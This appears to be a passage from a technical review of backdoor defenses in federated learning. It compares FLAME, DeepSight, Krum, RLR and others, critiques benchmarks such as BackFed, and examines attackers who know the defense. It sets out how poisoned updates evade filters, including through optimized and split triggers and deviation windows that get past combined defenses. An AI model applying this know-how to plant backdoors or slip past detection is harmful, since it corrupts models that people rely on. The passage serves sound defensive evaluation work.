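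The main measure in the FLAME paper wouldn't show it either. Nguyen and colleagues report a "true negative rate" of 100 percent on the same kind of Reddit data. That rate usually means the share of honest clients that the defense accepts, but their formula gives the share of accepted clients that are honest. In the example above, FLGuard accepted 51 clients, all honest, so it would score 100 percent by their formula and 57 percent by the usual definition.

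*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) describes rejecting honest clients as a common problem for detection methods, especially when some attackers plant a backdoor while others try to ruin the whole model. The paper promotes a rival detector, but the FLGuard figures support its general claim.

### What secure aggregation rules out

In the most common design for secure aggregation, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel when the server sums the uploads.

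Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of +0.04, +0.02 and −0.01 to one weight. A and B share the number 5, A and C share −3, and B and C share 2. The first client in each pair adds the shared number to its update, and the second subtracts it from its own.

| Client | Calculation | Upload |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 + 5 − 3 | 2.04 |
| B | 0.02 − 5 + 2 | −2.98 |
| C | −0.01 + 3 − 2 | 0.99 |
| Sum | | 0.05 |

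The server gets the correct total, 0.05, but it can learn almost nothing from the separate uploads. Real protocols use much larger random numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so a single upload reveals nothing. They also need a way to remove the random numbers of clients that drop out partway through.

Secure aggregation rules out every defense in the table that needs individual updates or models: Krum, FoolsGold, FLAME, AlignIns, FLTrust, DeepSight, BackdoorIndicator, FLDetector, AGSD, the median and the trimmed mean. It also rules out unlearning methods that need a history of individual updates. CrowdGuard can't use ordinary secure aggregation either, although its enclaves are meant to protect privacy in another way. CRFL, fine-tuning, BaFFLe, distributed pruning and the client-side defenses can work with secure aggregation because the server needs only the combined model or separate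 reports from clients.

RFA works with secure aggregation because it needs only sums. RLR could in principle work too, since it uses the sum of the updates and the sum of their signs, and clients could upload the signs separately. But the server couldn't check that each sign was +1 or −1, so a malicious client could upload +50 and have its vote counted 50 times.

Clipping is the main exception among defenses that normally need to see individual clients' updates. Each client can shrink its own update and attach a zero-knowledge proof that the update is within the size limit, which reveals nothing else about it. The server rejects any upload without a valid proof. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) covers one such system, RoFL.

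A proof of length doesn't show an update's direction, so it can't replace FLAME's clustering. The server also has to announce the length limit in advance, but FLAME and DeepSight set theirs to the median length of each round's updates, which the server can't calculate if the lengths are hidden.

The FLAME paper proposes another solution that uses two servers. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts that sum to it and sends one part to each server. The servers then run the whole defense together without either one seeing an update. This protects privacy only if the two servers don't share what they receive. It also requires a simpler clustering method, because running the original method this way would take a lot of computing resources.

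The conflict between privacy and security affects the choice of defense. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues warn that inspecting updates to learn about clients' training data can make it easier to infer private information. Rieger and colleagues argue that DeepSight is no worse for privacy than FedAvg, whose server also receives every update. This is true of plain FedAvg, but a system that uses secure aggregation would have to give up that protection to run DeepSight.

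### Reported results that can't be ranked

The comparison table in the 2023 survey by Nguyen and colleagues also has a column for attack success rate (ASR). It lists 0 percent for FLAME and DeepSight, at most 2.4 percent for FLDetector, at most 9 percent for RLR and 13 percent for distributed pruning. The column is blank for 7 of the 16 defenses, including BaFFLe, CRFL, FL-WBC and weak differential privacy. It would be hasty to rank the defenses from this column, with FLAME and DeepSight first, RLR well behind them, and the blanks last.

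Ranking the defenses by these figures would be a mistake, because each figure comes from the designers' own tests. The next table shows tests from the original papers that match three of the survey's figures.

| Defense | Task | Malicious clients | ASR without defense | ASR with defense | ASR with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Images (CIFAR-10) | 20 of 100 | 81.9% | 0% | Not given |
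| DeepSight | Word prediction (Reddit) | 10 in rounds of 100 | 100% | 0% | Not given |
| RLR | Images (CIFAR-10) | 4 of 40 | 88.6% | 9.0% | 6.6% |

The last column changes how to read RLR's result. The attackers wanted the model to classify dogs as horses when the picture contained a plus sign, but Ozdayi and colleagues found that an unattacked model already did so 6.6 percent of the time. RLR's 9 percent ASR is therefore only 2.4 points above the normal level. In their handwriting test, an unattacked model mislabeled 21.1 percent of the marked digits, so even a perfect defense might have had an ASR far above 9 percent.

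The survey also seems to have chosen its figures inconsistently. RLR had an ASR of zero in both of its main tests, and the 9 percent comes from a smaller additional test. FLAME's zero applies only to the constrain-and-scale attack, in which the attacker makes its updates resemble ordinary ones. Against three other backdoor attacks in the same paper, FLAME's ASR was 0.5, 3.2 and 4.0 percent. DeepSight's ASR reached 1.1 percent when attackers tried to hide 13 kinds of malicious network traffic at once. If the survey had used the main tests for all three defenses, each would have an ASR of zero.

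The survey's accuracy column has the same problem. It lists a change of about half a percentage point for FLAME, but in the test where FLAME's ASR was 4.0 percent, accuracy was five points lower than for the attacked model without a defense (79.3 percent compared with 84.3 percent).

A blank in the ASR column means that the paper didn't report a comparable figure, not that the defense failed. Andreina and colleagues mainly measured how often BaFFLe missed a poisoned update or rejected a clean one, and Xie and colleagues measured the size of the trigger that CRFL could provably withstand. Neither result converts directly into an ASR.

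Surveys can't make defenses comparable just by collecting more figures. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues complain that the vast majority of earlier surveys ran no experiments, which makes it impossible to compare defenses under the same conditions. The original tests also vary in difficulty. In a review of 50 papers on defenses, Khan and colleagues found that about 30 percent used only MNIST, a dataset on which models are naturally hard to poison, and 40 percent used simple attacks. A low ASR in such a paper may be due more to an easy test than to a strong defense.

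### How many attackers a defense tolerates

The share of attackers in a comparison table can be an assumed limit or a value used in an experiment, and the survey mixes the two. "Under 50%" for FLAME is an assumed limit. "At most 45%" for DeepSight is the largest share in one experiment, and Rieger and colleagues also assume a limit of one half. The 3.33% for weak differential privacy comes from the setup of Sun and colleagues' test, which had one attacker among 30 clients per round, so it should not be read as the most the defense can tolerate.

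In discussing these figures, Nguyen and colleagues also claim that FLAME, DeepSight and two other defenses "required a large percentage of malicious clients (up to 50%) to be present" to detect and exclude them. If this were true, FLAME would be nearly useless against a few malicious phones among thousands of honest ones.

FLAME's filter only needs a group that contains more than half the clients, so the condition is easier to meet when there are fewer attackers. Among 100 clients, 95 honest ones are available to form a group of 51 if there are 5 attackers, but only 55 are available if there are 45. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the share of attackers from 25 to 60 percent, FLAME worked below 50 percent and failed above it.

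The survey's explanation is that these filters put the poisoned updates into one group and treat the rest as honest. This fits Auror, an older defense that splits clients into two groups, much better than it fits FLAME, which can label each poisoned update as a separate outlier. It fits FL-WBC, one of the other two defenses, even less, because FL-WBC doesn't exclude any clients.

The survey probably presents the share of malicious clients that these defenses tolerate as one they require. However, FLAME's main image test had 20 percent malicious clients, and the test that varied the share started at 25 percent. The paper therefore provides less direct evidence about small shares, although the design should handle them. The server may also reject more honest clients when there are few attackers, because if it still keeps only slightly more than half the clients, most of those it rejects will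 be honest.

### Why a better defense can have a longer list

More demanding tests usually reveal more problems with a defense, so a defense with fewer stated limitations is not necessarily better. Ali and colleagues report several drawbacks of AGSD, including a test in which its accuracy fell to 9 percent, while Molina-Coronado discusses only the computation that client-side patching requires. But the patching tests used only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and at most 40 percent malicious clients, while the AGSD tests included traffic signs and up to 85 percent malicious clients.

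This doesn't show that AGSD is better. A collapse to 9 percent accuracy, even when honestly reported, would rule it out for many hospitals. But a reader can't tell whether patching would do any better on traffic signs, because nobody reported that test.

A more informative table would give each kind of limitation its own column and use three entries: "tested and worked", "tested and failed", and "not tested". FLAME's 100 percent true negative rate could easily lead someone to enter "tested and worked" for harm to unusual honest clients, so whoever fills in the table also has to check what each paper measured.

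Weaknesses that other researchers find later should go in a separate column. For example, *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients, and attributes this to non-IID data. Researchers try to break popular defenses more often, so a long list in that column may partly reflect a defense's popularity.

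## Testing defenses under the same conditions

A benchmark runs many defenses in one program with the same data, clients and attacks, so its results are much easier to compare than the figures each defense's designers report. Its rankings often differ greatly from those the designers' figures suggest, but they also change with the benchmark's settings.

### How BackFed works

Dao and colleagues built BackFed because papers on federated backdoors differ in almost every setting. For example, some split the data with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.2 and others with 0.9. Papers also rarely report whether the malicious clients all train on the same poisoned data, which can greatly affect how well an attack works and how long it lasts.

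The main tests use CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and 10 per round, and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, with 3,550 clients and 30 per round. Each test of a defense has four stages:

1. The server trains a clean model with plain FedAvg until it stops improving, which takes 2,000 rounds on CIFAR-10.
2. It switches on the defense and trains for another 15 percent as long with no attack, so that the model adjusts to the new rule.
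3. The attack runs for 300 rounds. The attacker controls 10 percent of the clients, and whenever the server selects one of them, it poisons 20 of every 64 training examples.
4. The attacker leaves, and 300 honest rounds follow.

The attacker doesn't know which defense the server runs. The server has no clean data, which rules out defenses such as FLTrust. The main result is the average attack success rate (ASR) over the last 30 rounds of the attack. Dao and colleagues also test a single-shot attack with enlarged updates. They measure accuracy separately by training models from scratch with each defense on and no attacker.

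### The best defense depends on the attack

The table shows ASR on CIFAR-10, in percent. A3FL and IBA are the two optimized-trigger attacks.

| Defense | Fixed patch, 300 rounds | Highest ASR in that test | Fixed patch, single-shot | A3FL, 300 rounds | IBA, 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 70.5 | 99.4 | 96.9 | 100 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 20.2 | 75.8 | 31.9 | 100 |
| RLR | 11.3 | 100 | 0.0 | 64.5 | 60.8 |
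| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 100 |
| Median | 59.5 | 90.9 | 49.8 | 98.9 | 100 |
| RFA | 81.0 | 95.9 | 23.3 | 99.4 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 94.6 | 0.8 | 100 | 100 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Krum is the best of the seven defenses against the long fixed-patch attack and the second worst against the single-shot one. Norm clipping hardly helps against the long attack but completely stops the single-shot attack, which depends on enlarged updates. Dao and colleagues say Krum fails against the single-shot attack because the enlarged updates are far from the honest ones but close to one another, so Krum selects them.

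That explanation requires several attackers in the same round, but the paper doesn't give the number, which readers need to compare Krum with clipping. According to the paper, all malicious clients take part in the one poisoned round. On CIFAR-10, that would mean all ten clients in the round were attackers, leaving Krum no honest update to choose. The trimmed mean's ASR of 0.8 percent is hard to reconcile with such a round, so there were probably fewer attackers.

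Dao and colleagues also conclude that Krum is reliable against multi-shot attacks and fails against single-shot attacks, but their tables don't support this as a general rule. On FEMNIST, Krum held the single-shot attack to a 0.6 percent success rate, while a multi-shot attack that used rare images as triggers succeeded 96.5 percent of the time. IBA succeeded against Krum every time on both datasets.

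RLR's 11.3 percent is misleading for a different reason. It covers only the last 30 rounds of the attack, when the attack success rate (ASR) happened to be low. ASR reached 100 percent at some point in the test and was still above 50 percent 97 rounds after the attack ended, so it must have swung widely. A user who ran the model when ASR was at 100 percent would have had no protection.

### Why a defense can be worse than none

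Four of the seven rules have a higher ASR than plain averaging in the long fixed-patch test. The server learning rate may explain part of the difference, so the result does not necessarily show that these rules help the attacker. Dao and colleagues set this rate to 0.1 for every defense that uses one, which slows both the planting and the fading of a backdoor.

Plain averaging and norm clipping fit that pattern on CIFAR-10. ASR peaked at 70.5 percent with plain averaging, and the backdoor lasted 263 rounds after the attack; the figures for norm clipping were 59.4 percent and 127 rounds. With the median, RFA, the trimmed mean and FoolsGold, ASR peaked above 90 percent but fell below half within 70 rounds. If those four rules took full steps while plain averaging took steps a tenth as long, the test compared step sizes as well as defenses. Dao and colleagues don't list which rules used the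 setting, so this is a guess. They recommend a rate of 0.4 to 0.6 in practice, which is higher than the rate in their comparison.

A defense that lowers ASR can also make the model much less accurate. When Dao and colleagues trained FEMNIST models from scratch with no attack, plain averaging reached 74.8 percent accuracy, norm clipping 73.3, the trimmed mean 70.8, Krum 68.2, the median 54.1, RLR 27.9 and FoolsGold 10.2. In the FEMNIST attack tests, RLR held the ASR of the fixed patch and A3FL to 0.2 percent, but those tests started from a model that plain averaging had already trained. A server that ran RLR from the first round would have a nearly useless model, which supports Ozdayi and colleagues' idea of switching RLR on late.

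### Catching attackers without stopping the attack

BackFed also includes detectors, which reject whole updates. The table gives results for five of them against the fixed-patch attack, in percent. "Caught" is the share of malicious updates the server rejected. False alarms are the honest updates it rejected in rounds with no attacker.

| Detector | Caught, CIFAR-10 | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Caught, FEMNIST | False alarms, FEMNIST |
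|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83.0 | 12.2 | 26.3 | 0.0 |
| FLDetector | 20.0 | 51.9 | 21.4 | 5 |
| DeepSight | 10.4 | 68.2 | 93.7 | 25.6 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6 | 81.6 | 42.7 | 99.1 |
| FLAME | 11.5 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 39.3 |

The ranking of the defenses by attackers caught nearly reverses between datasets. Multi-Krum caught the most on CIFAR-10 and DeepSight the fewest, but on FEMNIST DeepSight caught the most and Multi-Krum did poorly. Multi-Krum had a false-alarm rate of zero only because it is given the number of malicious updates in each round in advance, so it rejects no updates when that number is zero.

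FLAME's ASR of 84.2 percent is much worse than the 58.2 percent with no defense, and its detection figures suggest that this is because it disproportionately rejected benign updates. With 10 malicious clients among 100 and 10 clients drawn at random each round, about two thirds of rounds contain an attacker, and those rounds average 1.5 attackers. Malicious clients therefore send about 15 percent of the updates in those rounds. If a server rejected updates at random, about 15 percent of its rejections would be malicious, compared with 4.1 percent of FLAME's.

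Based on these figures, FLAME rejected roughly 4.2 updates per round, 4.0 of them honest. It caught 11.5 percent of the attackers, whereas rejecting the same number of updates at random would have caught 42 percent. Filtering thus raised the malicious share of the updates from about 15 to 23 percent. FLAME relies on honest updates forming the dense group, but in this test the poisoned updates were apparently closer to the middle than many of the honest ones, as in the earlier example where scattered honest updates led Krum to choose an attacker.

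FLDetector caught 21.4 percent of attackers on FEMNIST, but only 10.6 percent of its rejections were malicious, about what random rejection would give. On CIFAR-10, its results were identical against all five attacks. It caught 20 percent of attackers, and 40 percent of its rejections were correct. Removing the same five clients every time, two of them malicious, would produce these figures. With FLDetector, the model reached 74.1 percent accuracy on FEMNIST, the highest among the detectors, although Dao and colleagues write that FLDetector harms the model by removing too many honest clients.

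### What ASR measures when the trigger is optimized

In the detection tests on CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum caught 81.8 percent of the malicious updates from IBA, but the attack still succeeded 100 percent of the time.

Some poisoned updates did get through. The attacker sends about 300 in 300 rounds, so an 18 percent miss rate leaves about 55. But Multi-Krum also missed about 50 updates in the fixed-patch attack, and ASR there was only 12.2 percent. BackdoorIndicator caught 99.3 percent of IBA's updates, which leaves about two, and the ASR was still 100 percent. (BackdoorIndicator managed this by rejecting almost everything, since only 13.5 percent of its rejections were malicious.)

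The trigger probably accounts for most of the difference. IBA's triggers fooled the clean CIFAR-10 model up to 60 percent of the time before any poisoning, so the attack could still have an ASR of 60 percent against a filter that removed every poisoned update. ASR here measures both the planted backdoor and a weakness that ordinary training left in the model.

To separate the effect of poisoning from that of the optimized trigger, researchers can train a model with the same defense and no poisoning, optimize a trigger against that model, and measure its success. If the trigger succeeded 60 percent of the time, poisoning would account for at most 40 points of the 100 percent attack success rate under Multi-Krum. Dao and colleagues report this baseline only for plain averaging, so readers can't calculate poisoning's contribution under each defense from their tables. They conclude that detectors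 fail against optimized triggers because detection drops to near-random levels, but their tables show no such drop for Multi-Krum. Rejecting malicious updates can't remove a weakness that the model would have without them. A3FL, the other optimized trigger, had an attack success rate of only 17.2 percent against BackdoorIndicator, so defenses should also be judged separately against each attack.

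### Gaps and bugs

The 2025 paper reports no results for BackFed's one client-side defense in its main text or appendix. Its tables cover seven aggregation rules and six detectors. In the text experiments, enlarged updates kept ASR above 95 percent on both Reddit comments and tweets for 200 rounds after the attack ended, but Dao and colleagues tested no defenses in those experiments. The tables give one value for each test and no spread across repeated runs, so small differences are weak evidence that one defense is better than another.

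Dao and colleagues also found errors in earlier researchers' code. Most attacks add the trigger after rescaling the image's pixel values, although a real attacker has to add it to the original image. The official A3FL code allowed pixel values outside the valid range, and fixing this made the attack significantly weaker. The original Neurotoxin experiments used the same poisoned data for training and testing. The code for the 3DFed attack included a copy of DeepSight with a mistake that greatly impaired its ability to detect malicious updates, so 3DFed looked better at evading DeepSight than it was.

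In a revised version of the benchmark, Dao and colleagues say that bugs in the official code for several attacks inflated those attacks' reported results. A defense that did badly against the buggy code may do better against a corrected version. Dao and colleagues also say that most backdoor attacks need so much training time that a server could stop them by enforcing a deadline.

### Six pitfalls in 50 papers

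Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers for the same kind of problem. They found six common faults in the tests and measured the effect of each on the trimmed mean, FLDetector or FedRecover.

| Pitfall | How common | What Khan and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | About 30% rely on MNIST | With the trimmed mean, an attack cost less than 1 point of accuracy on MNIST and up to 50 on CIFAR-10 |
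| Similar data on every client | About 50% | Accuracy under attack fell from 80 to 59% when they made the split more uneven |
| Slow training | About 40% | On MNIST, an attack cost 15 points with slow training and 2 with FedAvg |
| Few clients | 76% don't test phone-like systems | Below 2% malicious clients, an attack had no effect even on plain averaging |
| Weak attacks | About 40% | A stronger attack cut accuracy to 51% instead of 59% |
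| Only overall accuracy | 96% | Accuracy varied a lot from client to client |

The row on uneven data is the most convincing. Without an attack, the same change in the split lowered accuracy only from 88 to 86 percent, so nearly all of the 21-point drop came from the attack. Uneven data spreads out the honest updates, which makes malicious ones harder to distinguish from them.

"Slow training" refers to FedSGD, in which each client sends a single gradient instead of training locally first. FedSGD needed 2,000 rounds on MNIST, while FedAvg needed 50, so the attacker had 40 times as many rounds to attack under FedSGD.

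Comparisons of backdoor defenses should use these results cautiously, because all the experiments used untargeted attacks, which try to ruin the whole model. In most of them, 20 percent of clients were malicious. The result for few malicious clients probably doesn't apply to backdoors. In that test, a word-prediction task with about 300,000 clients, 6,000 attackers (2 percent) couldn't lower overall accuracy. A backdoor needs far fewer malicious clients because it affects so few inputs. For example, Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached 50 percent success with 8 of about 80,000 clients.

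The slow-training result may not transfer either, since many backdoor tests begin after the model has finished learning. But the point about easy datasets seems general. Khan and colleagues found that FLDetector caught every malicious client on MNIST and none on FEMNIST. Dao and colleagues found that it did no better than chance against backdoors on FEMNIST.

### The wider literature on backdoor defenses

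The same habits appear outside federated learning. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček et al., 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses of all kinds, nearly all from nine leading security and machine-learning conferences. More than 73 percent test on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20 percent use ImageNet-1K, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Most papers don't discuss how the defense affects a model without a backdoor, and few report running time.

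At the security conferences, about 80 percent of papers report ASR but only 39 percent report accuracy on clean inputs. So at least two in five report ASR without clean accuracy, unless they list accuracy under another name. Without the accuracy, a reader can't tell a successful defense from one that destroyed the model. About 58 percent of all the papers consider an attacker who knows the defense, although Abad and colleagues write in the review's introduction that such tests almost never happen.

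They also completed nearly 2,800 experiments of their own to compare defenses. Two defenses worked well on MNIST, with accuracy of 92 to 99 percent and attack success rates of about 10 to 18 percent. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift removed the backdoor and kept the model usable. But a defense that works on a hard dataset may not work on an easier one. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of medium difficulty, Metasift suppressed the hardest triggers only by reducing accuracy to single digits.

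These experiments are of little help in choosing a federated defense. Metasift, for instance, works on the training data before training begins, and a federated server never sees that data. The experiments do show that the choice of dataset can change how defenses rank even when one person controls all the data, so non-IID clients are only part of the problem.

### Split triggers and extra attackers

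Unequal conditions can also mislead researchers about attacks, which then affects how they test defenses. The reputation of split triggers comes from an unequal comparison between four attackers, each with one piece of the trigger, and a single attacker with the whole trigger.

Lian and colleagues reproduced that result with enlarged updates on CIFAR-10. After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger's ASR was 8.5 points higher than the single attacker's. But four attackers who each used the whole trigger were 22.8 points ahead of the single attacker, and they beat the split trigger in every repetition. When the single attacker sent four poisoned updates instead of one, it came within 6.1 points of those four attackers. The benefit therefore came mainly from the number of poisoned updates rather than the number of clients sending them.

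In their other experiments, the effect of splitting the trigger depended on where the pieces were placed. With the pieces close together, as in the original attack, splitting lowered ASR on CIFAR-10 by 9.6 points after 100 honest rounds. With the pieces in the corners of the image, it raised ASR by 16.6 points. The effect of placement also helps explain why Dao and colleagues found split triggers weaker than a fixed patch in BackFed, where both attacks had the same number of clients.

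Lian and colleagues nearly made their own comparison unfair. They chose the attackers' number of training passes by testing the whole trigger, and with that setting the split trigger trailed by up to 56.1 points on small networks. When each attack used its own best setting, the split trigger did slightly better. Comparisons of defenses can be unfair in the same way if one defense's rivals run with settings chosen for a different dataset.

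Splitting the trigger changes what the model learns. In the main experiments, a single piece reached a median of 86 percent of the whole trigger's ASR on models trained with pieces, compared with 19 percent on models trained with the whole trigger. A defense could in principle block the whole trigger and leave a piece working. Lian and colleagues checked 15 papers that test against split triggers, including those on FLAME, DeepSight, RLR and AlignIns, and none measured single pieces. The danger is only theoretical so far, because in their own repair tests no piece kept working after the whole trigger had stopped.

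The position of the pieces may matter more in practice. Lian and colleagues tried to repair backdoored models with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it, much as FLIP does. With the corner layout, the split backdoor still worked 58.4 percent of the time after the repair, versus 35.4 percent for the whole trigger. Both figures are averages over five repetitions.

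### One defense, two benchmarks

Lian and colleagues also tested four defenses against their four attackers with the whole trigger. The first three columns show ASR, and all figures are percentages.

| Defense | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Malicious updates accepted, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 0.2 | 1.4 | 9.4 | 5 |
| FLTrust | 0.2 | 2.7 | 20.6 | 64 |
| FLAME | 0.1 | 1.7 | 27.7 | 22 |
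| Clipping with noise | 0.4 | 66.2 | 71.5 | 100 |

All four defenses look perfect on MNIST. Anyone who tested only on that dataset would choose clipping with noise, which needs the least computation but fails on the other two datasets. FLTrust accepted most of the malicious updates on CIFAR-10 and still did fairly well, probably because it gave them little weight. A defense can therefore catch few attackers and still keep ASR fairly low, which is another reason not to use the share of attackers caught as a substitute for ASR.

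Multi-Krum did well on CIFAR-10 in both benchmarks, with an ASR of 9.4 percent here and 12.2 percent in BackFed. Lian and colleagues configured it for two attackers in every round instead of giving it the true number, so its good result doesn't depend on knowing that number.

FLAME's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 27.7 percent in Lian and colleagues' test, 84.2 percent in BackFed, and zero in its designers' main test. Several differences in setup could explain the gap. BackFed had 10 malicious clients out of 100, while Lian and colleagues had four. Their attackers also trained for six passes per round while honest clients trained for two, which probably made the malicious updates easier to detect.

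A programming error is another possibility. Lian and colleagues' first CIFAR-10 tests failed because their program sent batch-normalization statistics, which are running averages of the network's activity rather than trained weights, through the defenses along with the weights. They corrected the program and repeated every CIFAR-10 defense test. Dao and colleagues warn that FLAME's clustering is sensitive to its settings and that their own version may contain errors. The 84.2 percent is good evidence that FLAME can fail badly, but it will remain weak evidence that FLAME usually does until somebody runs both versions under the same conditions.

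### A checklist for a fair test

1. Give every defense the same starting model, data split, number of clients per round and server learning rate. Fix the honest clients' training settings too, because they alone can change how long a backdoor lasts.
2. Run plain averaging under the same attack, and run every defense from the first round with no attack.
3. Measure how often each trigger fools a model that nobody poisoned. For an optimized trigger, optimize it again for that model.
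4. Include single-shot and multi-shot attacks, with at least one fixed, one optimized and one semantic trigger.
5. Record how many malicious updates reach the server in each round and how many the defense accepts. Compare a detector with random rejection of the same number of updates.
6. Use at least one dataset harder than MNIST and one that real users' data divides naturally.
7. Allow the same number of trials for tuning each attack and each defense, and don't let the defender tune against the trigger used in the final test.
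8. Report the average and highest ASR during the attack, then the ASR after a fixed number of honest rounds.
9. Report accuracy for each client or class as well as overall, along with the share of honest updates rejected and the extra computing time.
10. Compare a split trigger with the same number of attackers using the whole trigger, and test each piece separately.
11. Repeat every test with at least five random seeds, report the spread, and publish the code.
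12. Add an attacker who knows the defense.

A small version of this comparison is feasible. A team could compare six defenses and plain averaging on two datasets, using three triggers, each with two kinds of timing, plus a run with no attack. That makes seven conditions for each method on each dataset, or 490 runs in total with five seeds. Lian and colleagues completed the same number in their main experiment.

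## Testing defenses against an attacker who knows them

A benchmark can run the same attacks against every defense, but testing defenses against an attacker who knows them takes more work because researchers have to design a separate attack for each one. Few have done this for backdoors in federated learning, and several of them tested mainly their own defense.

### How much the attacker knows

Papers use the word "adaptive" for attackers with very different amounts of knowledge.

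| What the attacker knows | Example |
|---|---|
| What any client sees, but not which defense is running | Dao and colleagues' benchmark |
| Also which defense is running and how it works | Zhang and colleagues' test of FLIP |
| Also the defense's settings | Sun and colleagues' attacker, who knew the clipping limit |
| Also every honest update in the round, before sending its own | Fenaux and colleagues' tests |

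"Adaptive" can also describe the trigger instead of the attacker. Dao and colleagues use "adaptive triggers" to mean optimized triggers, which don't require the attacker to know the defense.

An attacker who knows the defense can ignore that knowledge, so their best attack is at least as strong as the best attack available without it. Experiments don't always show this, because researchers may not find the best attack. On CIFAR-10, for example, the attacker who knew about FLIP had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than the ordinary attacker. The informed attacker could have used the ordinary attack, so the ordinary attack's ASR of 22.9 percent is the better estimate of what FLIP allows.

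An attacker's knowledge of a defense is also separate from its control over the compromised clients. An attacker may know everything about the defense but be able to change only those clients' data, not the updates they upload.

### What a list of attacks can show

If a defense has to withstand any attack, its strength depends on the worst one. A test covers only some attacks, so

$$\max_{a \,\in\, \text{tested attacks}} \mathrm{ASR}(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \,\in\, \text{all attacks}} \mathrm{ASR}(a)$$

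Testing a defense against a few attacks gives only an upper bound on its strength, because an untested attack may succeed more often. Suppose three attacks succeed at most 20 percent of the time against one defense and up to 60 percent of the time against another. The first defense's success is provisional, since a fourth attack might succeed 95 percent of the time. The second defense's failure is already established, because no new attack can bring its worst result below 60 percent.

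Testing a defense against more attacks helps only if some of them exploit that defense. A proof like CRFL's avoids this problem, but only for the models and small triggers it covers.

### Large and small deviations

Fenaux and colleagues try to explain in general why informed attackers succeed, using each attack's deviation from the honest updates:

$$\delta = \left\|\,\mathbb{E}[\bar\Delta_{\text{honest}}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar\Delta_{\text{malicious}}]\,\right\|$$

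Filters and bounds work best against large deviations, and repair works best against small ones. Suppose a filter stops every attack with a deviation above $\delta_1$, and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with a deviation below $\delta_2$. An attack can then succeed against the combination only if

$$\delta_2 \le \delta \le \delta_1$$

Suppose an attacker can get past the filter with any deviation up to $\delta_1 = 4$, and past fine-tuning with any deviation of at least $\delta_2 = 3$. To get past both, it needs a deviation between 3 and 4. If better fine-tuning raised $\delta_2$ to 5, no deviation would get past both defenses.

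Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defenses closes the gap completely, but don't prove it. They also conclude that any filter or bound used alone must leave an attacker some way to succeed, because it has to let small updates through for the model to learn. This doesn't quite follow, since an update small enough to pass may also be too small to plant a working backdoor. The claim that single defenses fail therefore depends on the experiments.

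The framework also reduces each attack to one number, its deviation. But FLAME, for example, filters updates by direction, so two attacks with the same deviation could have very different chances of getting past it.

### Results with 20 clients

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, divided evenly among 20 clients. The attacker knew the defense, its settings and all the honest updates. Fenaux and colleagues raised the number of malicious clients to as many as eight and considered a defense broken once the attack success rate (ASR) passed 50 percent.

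The tests included two defenses not described earlier, median-of-means and Multi-Metrics. Median-of-means divides the clients into random groups, averages the updates within each group, and takes the median of those averages for each weight. Multi-Metrics scores each client by its distances and angle to the others and keeps the 30 percent with the best scores.

The table shows how many malicious clients broke each defense, followed by ASR and accuracy in percent. The last column gives results for the number of malicious clients that broke the combination, or for eight if none did.

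| Defense | Attackers needed | ASR / accuracy with eight | Attackers needed with fine-tuning added | ASR / accuracy with fine-tuning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 / 84.6 | | |
| Fine-tuning alone | 1 | 98.7 / 82.2 | | |
| Krum | 1 | 100 / 79.9 | More than 8 | 26.9 / 76.0 |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 100 / 86.3 | 4 | 67.9 / 83.5 |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 100 / 84.3 | 2 | 84.7 / 79.1 |
| FLAME | 2 | 98.3 / 80.1 | More than 8 | 13.7 / 74.9 |
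| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 99.3 / 78.6 | More than 8 | 35.5 / 79.6 |

Every defense failed when used alone, and accuracy did little to reveal the backdoor. The undefended model was 84.6 percent accurate even though the backdoor worked almost every time. FLAME's threshold of two attackers is borderline, because the attack success rate with two was only 55.6 percent.

Adding fine-tuning helped Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics a lot and norm clipping somewhat, but median-of-means still failed with two attackers. In the framework's terms, the median lets through larger deviations than fine-tuning can remove. But the framework didn't predict which pairs would work, so this describes the result more than it explains it.

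The loss in accuracy depends on the baseline. With eight attackers, adding fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 5.2 points for FLAME and 3.9 for Krum, but raised it by 1.0 for Multi-Metrics. Compared with the undefended model, the three combinations were 5.1 to 9.8 points less accurate.

Fenaux and colleagues call the three combinations "undefeated", meaning only that ASR stayed below 50 percent. Knowing the defense still helped the attacker a good deal. With Multi-Metrics and fine-tuning, more than a third of triggered images produced the attacker's label. Against ordinary attacks with the same number of malicious clients, the combinations usually held ASR to between 3 and 4 percent, except that a model-replacement attack on Krum with fine-tuning succeeded 21.7 percent of the time.

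A server also has to decide when to stop fine-tuning, even though it can't measure ASR. Fenaux and colleagues ran 100 passes through the clean data and kept the model from the pass with the highest accuracy. In all 12 cases they checked, that model was also the most accurate of those with an ASR below 50 percent.

They repeated the tests with uneven data and with MNIST. The table shows how many attackers it took to break each defense alone, then the attack success rate (ASR) with fine-tuning and eight attackers.

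| Setting | Krum | FLAME | Multi-Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, even split | 1, then 26.9% | 2, then 13.7% | 4, then 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven split | 1, then 19.9% | 4, then 12.6% | 2, then 37.9% |
| MNIST | 1, then 11.7% | 8, then 21.8% | 4, then 37.1% |

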